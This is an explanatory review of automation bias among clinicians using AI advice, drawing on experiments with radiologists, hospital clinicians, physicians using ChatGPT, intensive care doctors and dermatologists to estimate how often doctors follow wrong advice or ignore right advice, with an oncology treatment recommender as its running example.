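# Automation bias in clinicians, and whether an AI treatment recommender makes every doctor a cancer expert

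## What is automation bias, and what does a treatment recommender do?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, even when other available information contradicts it. Psychologists first studied it in cockpits, and researchers have since looked for it in doctors who use software to help them read heart tracings, prescribe drugs or examine scans. It matters in cancer care because of treatment recommenders, programs that take a patient's details and return one or more treatments, often in ranked order. Backers of IBM's Watson for Oncology promised that the program would give any doctor the judgement of a cancer specialist. Others now make similar claims for newer systems, including large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models behind products such as ChatGPT. Whether such systems can do this depends on both the quality of their advice and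 how doctors use it.

Suppose an oncologist in a small hospital mostly treats bowel and lung cancer, and a 61-year-old woman comes to her after surgery for breast cancer. The oncologist enters the patient's age, tumour stage and laboratory results into a treatment recommender. The program lists several chemotherapy regimens and labels doxorubicin with cyclophosphamide, then paclitaxel, as "recommended". Breast cancer specialists know this combination well. But doxorubicin can damage the heart, and an ultrasound report from two years ago, which nobody entered into the program, shows that this patient's heart pumps weakly.

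The oncologist is a non-specialist for this decision, meaning that it falls outside the disease area she regularly treats. If she reads the ultrasound report, she can see the conflict, but she may not know which other regimen a breast cancer specialist would choose instead.

If she prescribes the recommended regimen, she makes a commission error, which means doing something wrong because the system advised it. An omission error is failing to do something needed because the system did not prompt it. She would make one if no reminder appeared and she therefore skipped the heart scan she normally orders before giving doxorubicin. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, anticipates another commission error, in which doctors who defer to a model sometimes start HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection, a fungal disease.

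The opposite error is under-use, which means rejecting or discounting correct advice that would have improved the decision. Our oncologist would have made this error if the program had ranked a regimen without doxorubicin first and she had overruled it in favour of the one she remembered from her training. Older research on people and machines calls this "disuse". In a doctoral thesis on automation bias among clinicians, Goddard found that researchers had deliberately studied disuse far more than over-reliance.

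Complacency is closely related to automation bias. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, defines complacency as the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. An oncologist who has seen fifty sensible recommendations and no longer opens the old ultrasound reports is complacent. One who opens the report, sees the weak heart and still defers to the label shows automation bias most clearly. An observer may not be able to tell the two apart, because both patients get doxorubicin. AHRQ also warns of deskilling, in which clinicians who regularly use an aid lose the ability to work without it.

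All of these terms assume that the doctor still makes the decision. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) question that assumption by distinguishing decision support from decision substitution. They say software substitutes for the decision when no clinician could, within a reasonable time, assess the factors behind its recommendation well enough to adopt it as her own. A vendor may sell a product as support while busy clinicians use it as a substitute. It seems to follow that the same program can support a breast cancer specialist and replace the judgement of a colleague who treats bowel cancer, because the colleague has less knowledge to check it against.

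### From cockpits to clinics

The term "automation bias" comes from research that Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their collaborators did for NASA in the 1990s. They defined it as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, in this case relying on the machine's output. The researchers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error.

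In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that shows how strong the shortcut can be. Eighty undergraduates tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and reporting their position on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and other instruments never did. The aid gave correct directions for 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave wrong directions for six.

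On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not flag, while students with no aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directions, although the instruments in front of them showed otherwise, and only one student followed none. They underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave the right direction about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so too high an opinion of it does not explain their errors.

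These were students doing an unfamiliar task, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices. Their review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concluded that the bias occurs in both teams and individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They linked complacency to situations in which several tasks compete for a person's attention, and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because attention is central to both.

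*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is a systematic review focused on healthcare, though its search also covered aviation and other fields. It included 74 studies, most of which showed that people performed better overall with decision support. Few were designed to measure what happens when the support is wrong, and the relevant numbers often came from research on something else.

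Four of the healthcare studies were similar enough to combine. Across them, clinicians who worked with faulty computer output were wrong in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those who worked without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that the faulty output increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%), a figure that later papers often repeat. Three of the studies tested the reading of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders for drug infusions, and such orders are hardly advice in the same sense. None of the four concerned the choice of a cancer treatment, and Goddard herself calls the analysis small and indicative.

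### Four outcomes and two rates

When a system gives advice, that advice is right or wrong, and the doctor follows it or does not.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor does not follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Under-use, unless the doctor's own choice is just as good |
| Advice is wrong | Commission error | The doctor catches the system's error, or makes a different one |

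Omission errors fit the table only if silence counts as advice that nothing needs doing. Goddard takes roughly this view and classes acting on a false all-clear as an omission error.

Most evaluations report one number, the share of decisions that doctors get right with the system. That number combines all four cells. In Skitka's study, students with the aid scored 88.67 out of 100, and students without it scored 83.68. The aid helped on the 88 events where it worked, but students followed most of its wrong directions, and a reader can't tell this from the totals.

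Researchers measure automation bias by recording a doctor's decision before and after the advice appears, because a doctor who agrees with wrong advice may have reached the same wrong answer alone. Goddard regards the "negative consultation", in which a correct first answer becomes a wrong one, as the clearest measure. In the four studies in her review that reported negative consultations, they made up between 6% and 11% of cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure and found a rate of about 7%. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI estimates.

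Such percentages sound low partly because of what they are percentages of. A doctor can only be talked out of a correct answer if she had one and the advice was wrong, and in many cases neither is so. Two rates avoid this dilution:

- The rate of switching to right advice is the share of cases in which the doctor ends with the right answer, out of those in which her first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
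- The rate of switching to wrong advice is the share of cases in which the doctor ends with the wrong answer, out of those in which her first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

A low value of the first rate means under-use. A high value of the second means automation bias.

Goddard's own experiment shows how much the choice of denominator matters. She gave 26 British general practitioners 20 written prescribing cases each, 520 decisions in all, with advice that was correct 70% of the time. Accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. This was a net gain, since 13.1% of all decisions changed from wrong to right and 5.2% from right to wrong.

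Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random, so the doctors' first answers were probably right about half the time whether the advice was good or bad. On that assumption, good advice could have corrected a wrong answer in about 180 decisions and did so in 68 (38%), while bad advice could have changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 79 and did so in 27 (34%). These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the doctors switched to wrong advice almost as readily as to right advice, and that their answers improved overall mainly because the advice was right more often than not.

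A simple formula makes the dependence explicit. Let *p* be the share of cases that the doctor gets right alone and *a* the share in which the advice is right. Let *r* be the rate of switching to right advice and *w* the rate of switching to wrong advice. If the doctor and the system err independently of each other, then

change in accuracy = *a*(1 − *p*)*r* − (1 − *a*)*pw*

If the two rates from Goddard's experiment stayed the same, advice that was right 90% of the time would have raised these doctors' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while advice that was right half the time would have raised it by less than one. The doctor's own skill matters as much. A doctor who was right in 90% of cases without advice, and who switched answers as readily as these general practitioners did, would lose between six and seven points by consulting the same system that helped the general practitioners.

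In practice the rates vary. Experts may well switch less often than novices. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of medication decisions, highly accurate automation increases automation bias, making clinicians less able to detect the remaining failures. More accurate software could therefore raise both *a* and *w*.

### Why treatment advice is harder to judge than an image reading

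The discussion so far assumes that someone knows which answer was right, which is often a fair assumption in image reading. When a radiologist suspects cancer on a mammogram, a surgeon or radiologist takes a tissue sample and a pathologist checks it for cancer. Researchers can also count many of the cancers a reader missed by waiting for them to appear. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the others found 5.0. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000) than without it (1.76 per 1,000).

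A biopsy can establish that the woman in the example has breast cancer, and of what type, but no scan or biopsy can confirm that a chemotherapy regimen was the right choice for her. She will receive only one regimen, so nobody will find out how she would have fared on another. Her outcome may take years to become clear, and even then it is weak evidence about the quality of the decision, because cancers sometimes return after the best available treatment and sometimes don't return after a poor one. Some mistakes surface sooner, possibly including those that damage a weak heart. But a doctor could keep accepting a slightly inferior regimen for years without any sign that something was wrong.

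There is also often more than one acceptable answer. Two breast cancer specialists may reasonably choose different regimens for the same patient, because one may protect slightly better against relapse while the other carries slightly less risk of lasting harm. The right balance depends partly on what the patient wants. Cases therefore do not always fit neatly into one row of the table above. A doctor who chooses a sound alternative to the recommended regimen has not under-used the system, but a study that accepts only one answer per case will count her choice as under-use.

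The right choice may also depend on facts the software never receives. Janhonen and colleagues give an example from hospital discharge planning, which is closer to treatment advice in this respect than image reading is. An algorithm clears a patient for physical therapy at home based on the medical record. But the patient cannot walk even on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to the bedroom. The recommendation might be valid given the data the algorithm had, but it would still be a bad one.

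The answer that a study counts as correct is its reference standard. For a mammogram, this can be a biopsy result. Treatment decisions have no ready-made correct answer, so researchers usually use a clinical guideline, the opinion of a few experts, or the decision of a tumour board. A tumour board, also called a multidisciplinary team, is a meeting where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. It typically includes surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists. The board's decision is an expert judgement, but another board might have decided differently.

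Studies of treatment recommenders often report concordance, the share of cases in which the system's recommendation matches the doctors' choice. Concordance equals accuracy only if the doctors' choice was right in every case and was the only right one.

Researchers cannot knowingly recommend a harmful regimen for a real patient, so they use vignette studies to test how doctors react to wrong advice. In these experiments, doctors decide on written or simulated cases. Goddard's prescribing experiment was one of them. Prescribing experts validated a correct and an incorrect answer for each case beforehand, so she could say exactly how often the advice was wrong and how it affected the doctors' decisions. Vignette studies are less realistic than clinical practice, however. A doctor working through twenty invented patients may check the advice less carefully than she would in clinic, because nobody's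 health is at risk, or more carefully, because she has no full waiting room.

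## How often do doctors follow AI advice that is wrong?

Researchers who planted errors in computer advice found that doctors failed to reject the wrong advice between about one time in six and about four times in five. The low figure comes from intensive care physicians who saw dangerously wrong drug doses, and the high one from inexperienced radiologists who saw wrong ratings of mammograms. Most of the experiments tested diagnosis, and none tested the choice of a cancer treatment. Some compared wrong advice with right advice and others with no advice, and this choice greatly affects how bad the result looks.

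### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Sánchez takes the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

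| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. These percentages are rough because the 27 readers were split into three small groups.

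The opening run of 10 correct suggestions probably contributed a good deal to the radiologists' acceptance of wrong ones. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula for estimating a probability from a run of successes, gives a chance of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, that the next suggestion is right. Only 70% of the later suggestions were right. So the radiologists had decent evidence for trusting the system more than it deserved, although they could have checked its suggestions against the mammograms.

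A 30% error rate is, according to Sánchez, far above that of systems in clinical use, which limits how far the experiment's results apply to practice. The readings also had no consequences for any patient. The percentages in the table would probably change with the error rate, because a radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion every three or four cases has many chances to notice one and become wary, while one who sees a wrong suggestion once a month may have stopped looking for them. If the percentages stayed the same, inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly when the AI made 12 errors in 40, and about 78% when it made one.

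The middle column of the table shows how the radiologists performed when the AI's suggestion was right, not how they perform unaided. The drop of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists therefore combines what they gained from right suggestions with what they lost to wrong ones. If they would have rated 60% of these mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. Without unaided readings, nobody can tell what the real split was.

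In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez also reviews, ten British National Health Service breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. On those medians, the readers using AI missed a little under half of the cancers they would have found alone. These were omission errors, because the AI had not pointed to anything false. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with difficult cases and AI errors, so it too is weak evidence of how often this happens in a screening clinic.

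### A model that fails on one kind of patient

Errors in a deployed model often follow a pattern. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) gives the example of a model that underdiagnoses heart disease in women because it learned from the records of doctors who consistently did the same. One might expect doctors to catch a recurring error like this more easily than a random one.

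Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot meet the body's needs. The vignettes gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. Two vignettes had no AI predictions and served as the baseline. Six included an AI model's predictions, which were systematically biased in three of the vignettes. The remaining vignette included a consultation from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for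 hospital doctors.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, Healthcare Dive reports, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7%. The biased model therefore reduced accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model increased it. On these figures, a model that gave biased predictions for one patient in five would bring no benefit on average.

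The 11-point drop is hard to compare with the mammography results, though it looks smaller. Jabbour and colleagues measured the drop from clinicians' accuracy without AI, while Dratsch and colleagues measured it from radiologists' accuracy when the AI gave the right answer. The scoring also differed. Clinicians in the Jabbour study judged each patient for three diseases, and a biased prediction about one may not have changed their judgement of the other two. They could then score fairly well on a patient even if they got the main diagnosis wrong.

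The same study tested a popular remedy, which is to explain the model's predictions. Along with each prediction, about half of the clinicians (226 of the 457) saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Such explanations are meant to help doctors distrust a conclusion when the model has relied on an irrelevant part of the picture. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration had recommended explanations to make models easier to interpret.

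With the standard model and explanations, clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 points above baseline. With the biased model, clinicians were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. This difference was not statistically significant, so the true benefit could be nil or a few points. Even at face value, explanations recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost with the biased model. In an editorial published with the study, the Yale cardiologist Rohan Khera and colleagues expected the usual time pressure on clinicians to make such errors worse.

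### Would any wrong information do the same?

Doctors who use an LLM usually decide for themselves whether to consult it. Qazi and colleagues gave physicians the same choice in a randomised trial (*NEJM AI*, 2026). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which included training in evaluating a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference works. Half of the physicians could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

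Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average and the group given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group got the single most likely diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

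These averages cover all six cases, including the three without errors. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among physicians who read the errors. The calculation is rough, because a physician who noticed one error may have stopped trusting the sound recommendations too. The sample is also small, and the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled participants, but the results cover 44.

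Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. A later experiment, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different remedy on 72 physicians.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. A physician who gets a false statement from a textbook or a colleague will also do worse than one who gets a true statement. The trial's registration (Akhtar, 2025, *Trust or Verify?*) treats a larger gap between the two groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, but by that definition an error in a textbook would also cause automation bias.

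The objection seems right about the cause. The trial compares wrong recommendations with right ones from the same model, so it cannot separate the effect of the error from the effect of the source. The objection doesn't affect the practical finding that physicians who had taken a course on checking an LLM's output still missed errors in it.

A third group of physicians would settle the question if they read the same recommendations, with the same three errors, attributed to a senior colleague or a reference work. If they did as badly as the ChatGPT group, the errors alone would account for the result. If they did better, the difference would measure how much more readily physicians accept an error because it comes from a machine. It would also help to know whether the physicians checked the recommendations, since "automation bias" hardly describes the mistake of someone who weighs a plausible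 falsehood against the case notes and still believes it.

Comparison with a group that received no recommendations would also show whether flawed advice leaves doctors worse off than no advice. A small Japanese trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, had such a group. In it, 22 physicians read 16 vignettes, half of the physicians with a list of ten possible diagnoses from a working AI system and half without. The list omitted the correct diagnosis in eight of the cases. Qazi and colleagues could have added a similar group by recruiting another 22 physicians.

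### The same advice under a human name

An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), compared advice presented as coming from a machine with advice presented as coming from a colleague, though it did not use an LLM. It recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray and a short history, and was also shown findings and a proposed diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as having a track record on a par with experts.

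The label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from a machine, but they followed it just as much. Doctors' stated opinions of AI advice may therefore be a poor guide to whether they follow it.

In the study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses they were shown, and other physicians about 62%. These figures are calculated from the reported shares of physicians who erred on both of the cases with wrong advice and on neither. They measure acceptance fairly directly, because the study counted any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, even if the physician's own alternative was wrong. They do not measure how many physicians changed their minds, since the study did not record diagnoses before showing the advice. Some physicians would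 surely have made the same mistakes without it. The researchers chose two of the cases to exploit known blind spots in X-ray reading, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs.

The paper also concludes that physicians differ widely in how susceptible they are, but its results are close to what chance would produce if physicians within each group were equally susceptible. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each one, about 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both, compared with the 39% expected by chance. Two wrong cases per doctor are too few to identify the more susceptible ones, which may be why none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of practice, predicted susceptibility.

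On the whole, the study supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Doctors seem to defer to advice in general, including advice from a machine. This reading calls for caution because a sample of 265 physicians could miss a modest difference between the labels, and a brief X-ray report is unlike the fluent paragraphs of an LLM. Sánchez considers it plausible that such paragraphs sound more certain than the answer deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly.

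Wrong advice from software affects more patients than wrong advice from a colleague, though the source makes little difference to the individual patient. A colleague who is wrong about a drug misleads the few doctors who ask him, while a treatment recommender with the same fault gives the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses it.

### Unsafe doses in intensive care

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to testing a treatment recommender. In a simulated intensive care ward in London, 38 intensive care physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they set the next hour's dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. As with chemotherapy, there is no test for the right answer,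 and the physicians' own first prescriptions varied widely even though they had the same information.

Each physician first examined a mannequin, read the chart and the monitor, and could question a nurse played by a member of the research team. The physician then chose a dose and said whether she wanted a senior colleague's opinion. Next, a screen showed a recommendation that the physicians believed came from an AI system, with four kinds of explanation. She could then revise her dose, and had to say whether she would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Four of the six recommendations were safe. The two unsafe ones involved extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with already high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

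The physicians said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or about 63. They would not have stopped about seven others but asked for a senior opinion on them. They did neither for the remaining six or so. The paper's abstract adds the first two groups together and presents the total, 92%, as the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice. The physicians also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations.

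Junior physicians, those with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations, and senior physicians stopped 83%. The difference is not statistically significant. These shares do not quite fit the overall figure of 83%, so at least one of the three must be slightly off. Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28% for seniors. If those requests count as catching the error, the shares rise to 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. It is only fair to count them where a senior colleague is available, and an oncologist in a small hospital may have no breast cancer specialist to ask.

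Each physician had two unsafe cases. In one of them, the nurse then used a script to try up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, went from stopping the recommendation to accepting it.

Stopping a recommendation did not always mean ignoring it. Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each physician moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

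Suppose a physician would have given 0.2 units of vasopressor, sees a recommendation of 0.6, and settles on 0.3. She has not accepted the recommendation, but she has moved a quarter of the way towards it, so her influence score is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Influence scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Because the unsafe doses were further from normal practice, a similar score can mean a larger change in what the patient receives. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation and 0.01 after a safe one. Fluid doses shifted less after an unsafe recommendation, by an average of 40 millilitres per hour compared with 80 after a safe one. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to be the ones who asked for help.

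Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations or go back to the chart or the monitor to work out what was wrong. They probably recognised a bad dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen.

This helps explain why these physicians did so much better than the radiologists. They were deciding within their own specialty and had already settled on an answer. The errors were also obvious. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe or unsafe ratings, according to the companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The researchers had told participants that the system had so far been tested only on past records, not on patients during treatment.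 Participants were under no time pressure, and being asked whether to stop the system gave them a hint that it might need stopping.

The oncologist who usually treats bowel and lung cancer has few of these advantages when the AI recommends a breast cancer regimen. She may have no regimen of her own in mind to compare it with. Doxorubicin is also a normal drug at a normal dose, and it is wrong here only because this patient has a weak heart. The oncologist's chance of catching the error may be closer to that of the emergency physicians reading chest X-rays than to that of the intensive care physicians, but no experiment has tested a doctor in her position.

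### From the experiments to the clinic

These numbers don't measure how often doctors follow wrong advice in practice. The harm from wrong advice, (1 − *a*)*pw* in the earlier formula, depends on both how often the system errs and *w*, the rate at which doctors switch to wrong advice. The experiments provide evidence about *w*, but in nearly all of them the researchers set the error rate themselves.

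| Experiment | Participants | Wrong advice | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 cases, after 10 with right advice | Right advice |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | 3 of 6 predictions biased | No advice, on other cases |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases in one group | Error-free advice, in another group |
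| Gaube and colleagues | 265 physicians | 2 of 8 cases | Right advice |
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive care physicians | 2 of 6 cases | Safe advice, and the physician's own first dose |

The error rates in these studies are high because each doctor can review only a limited number of cases. If a system errs once in 100 cases, each doctor would have to review 200 cases to see two errors. Gaube and colleagues gave each physician only eight cases so that enough physicians would finish.

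Suppose that when a system errs, doctors would have been right on their own in 70% of cases, and that they switch to the wrong advice in half of those. If the system is wrong for 2% of patients, its errors turn 7 in every 1,000 decisions from right to wrong. If it is wrong for 20%, that rises to 70. The number depends heavily on how often the system is wrong, which none of these experiments set out to measure.

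The switching rate may not carry over to a working treatment recommender either, because researchers choose the errors they plant. Gaube and colleagues had six additional radiologists confirm that the wrong diagnoses were plausible, while Festor and colleagues made their unsafe doses extreme. Nobody knows where a working recommender's errors would fall between the two. They may also be more common in patients with unusual diseases or incomplete records, who are difficult for doctors too. A doctor would catch fewer of those errors, but following them would also do less additional harm, because she might well have been wrong anyway.

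Working conditions in a clinic differ from those in the studies in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Gaube and colleagues told participants that all eight cases would take 10 to 15 minutes and offered a raffle as the reward. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* reports that the Japanese physicians had two minutes per vignette. In a clinic, a doctor can order another test, call a colleague or see the patient again next week. But she also has other patients waiting, and a year of sensible recommendations from the AI may have made her more complacent than a volunteer in a short study.

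To measure the rate in practice, a hospital would have to record what its doctors intended to do for many real patients before they saw the advice, and later establish which advice had been wrong. A mammography service could check the advice against its biopsy results and its records of later cancers. An oncology department has no such check on a choice of regimen. It could ask a panel of specialists to review the recommendations, but it would then be measuring how often its doctors followed advice that the panel disagreed with.

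## How often do doctors ignore AI advice that is right?

Doctors who have made a mistake often stick to it after an AI system shows them the right answer. In one study, dermatologists kept their wrong answers nine times out of ten. Physicians who consulted an LLM about a patient with chest pain changed their minds more often, but probably still failed to correct more than half of their mistakes. Most of this evidence, like the evidence on wrong advice, comes from diagnosis, and none of these studies tested the choice of a cancer treatment.

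### Dermatologists who kept their first answer

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each image on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw the AI's rating beside their own and could move the slider again. The researchers simulated the AI, made it wrong on five images, and told participants at the start that it was about 80% accurate.

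The dermatologists were right in 63.9% of cases before they saw the AI's rating and 64.9% afterwards. If they had simply copied the AI, they would have been right in 79%. The study's counts show where the potential gain went:

| First answer and advice | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | 1,384 | 139 answers became right (10.0%) |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 569 | 82 answers became wrong (14.4%) |

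In the other 3,399 cases, the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. Under-use of correct AI advice left 1,245 mistakes uncorrected, far more than the 82 new mistakes that wrong advice created.

The percentages in the table are the two switching rates defined earlier. The dermatologists were slightly more likely to switch from a right answer to wrong advice than from a wrong answer to right advice, which is the opposite of what you would want. Küper and colleagues report that participants relied more on right advice, but they measured reliance by how far the slider moved, and the difference was very small. The images with wrong advice also seem to have been harder. Unaided, the dermatologists were right about 51% of the time on those images and 67% on the others, so they may have been less sure of the right answers they gave up.

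The scoring probably overstates how often the dermatologists ignored the AI. Any rating between 41 and 60 on the 100-point slider counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 45 to 58 on a malignant lesion had taken some notice of the AI, but the study still counted the mistake as uncorrected. The participants were also unpaid, and the AI gave no reasons that might have persuaded them.

More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and followed it less. But they were not more accurate in this study, so they had no better reason than their junior colleagues to discount the advice on these images.

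### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

A doctor can also consider good advice and still gain nothing from it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that first appeared in 2023, reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford, estimated the probability of each abnormality, and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI model's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI used only the image. As a reference standard, the researchers averaged the judgements of five experienced chest radiologists, who had both the X-ray and the history.

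The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the abnormality than to one without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85, and the researchers calculated that the best possible combination of its predictions and the radiologists' would reach 0.88, so each could add to the other's accuracy.

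Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions did not measurably reduce their error, although it brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. In a closing survey, only 16% of the radiologists said the AI was inaccurate.

The average effect combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and worse when it gave a middling one. The AI's prediction also made their estimates more accurate when they had been unsure, and less accurate when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

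Agarwal and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The researchers described how a radiologist combines the two sources with this formula:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

Odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. Someone who correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own judgement would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI (*b*) and 0.88 for their own judgement (*d*).

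Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI's prediction is ten times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If this evidence is independent of her own, she should raise her estimate to about 71%. With the estimated weights, she would raise it only to about 35%.

Giving the AI's predictions too little weight can't be the whole explanation, because a radiologist who moves her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still improves it. Underweighting can explain a small benefit, but not the harm from middling predictions.

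The other explanation is that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist notices a hazy patch and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI then gives 30%. Because 30% is twice the usual rate, a radiologist who treats it as a separate opinion will raise her estimate. But the AI's 30% already takes the hazy patch into account. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure to patients who have both the patch and the abnormality, 30% is a reason to lower her estimate.

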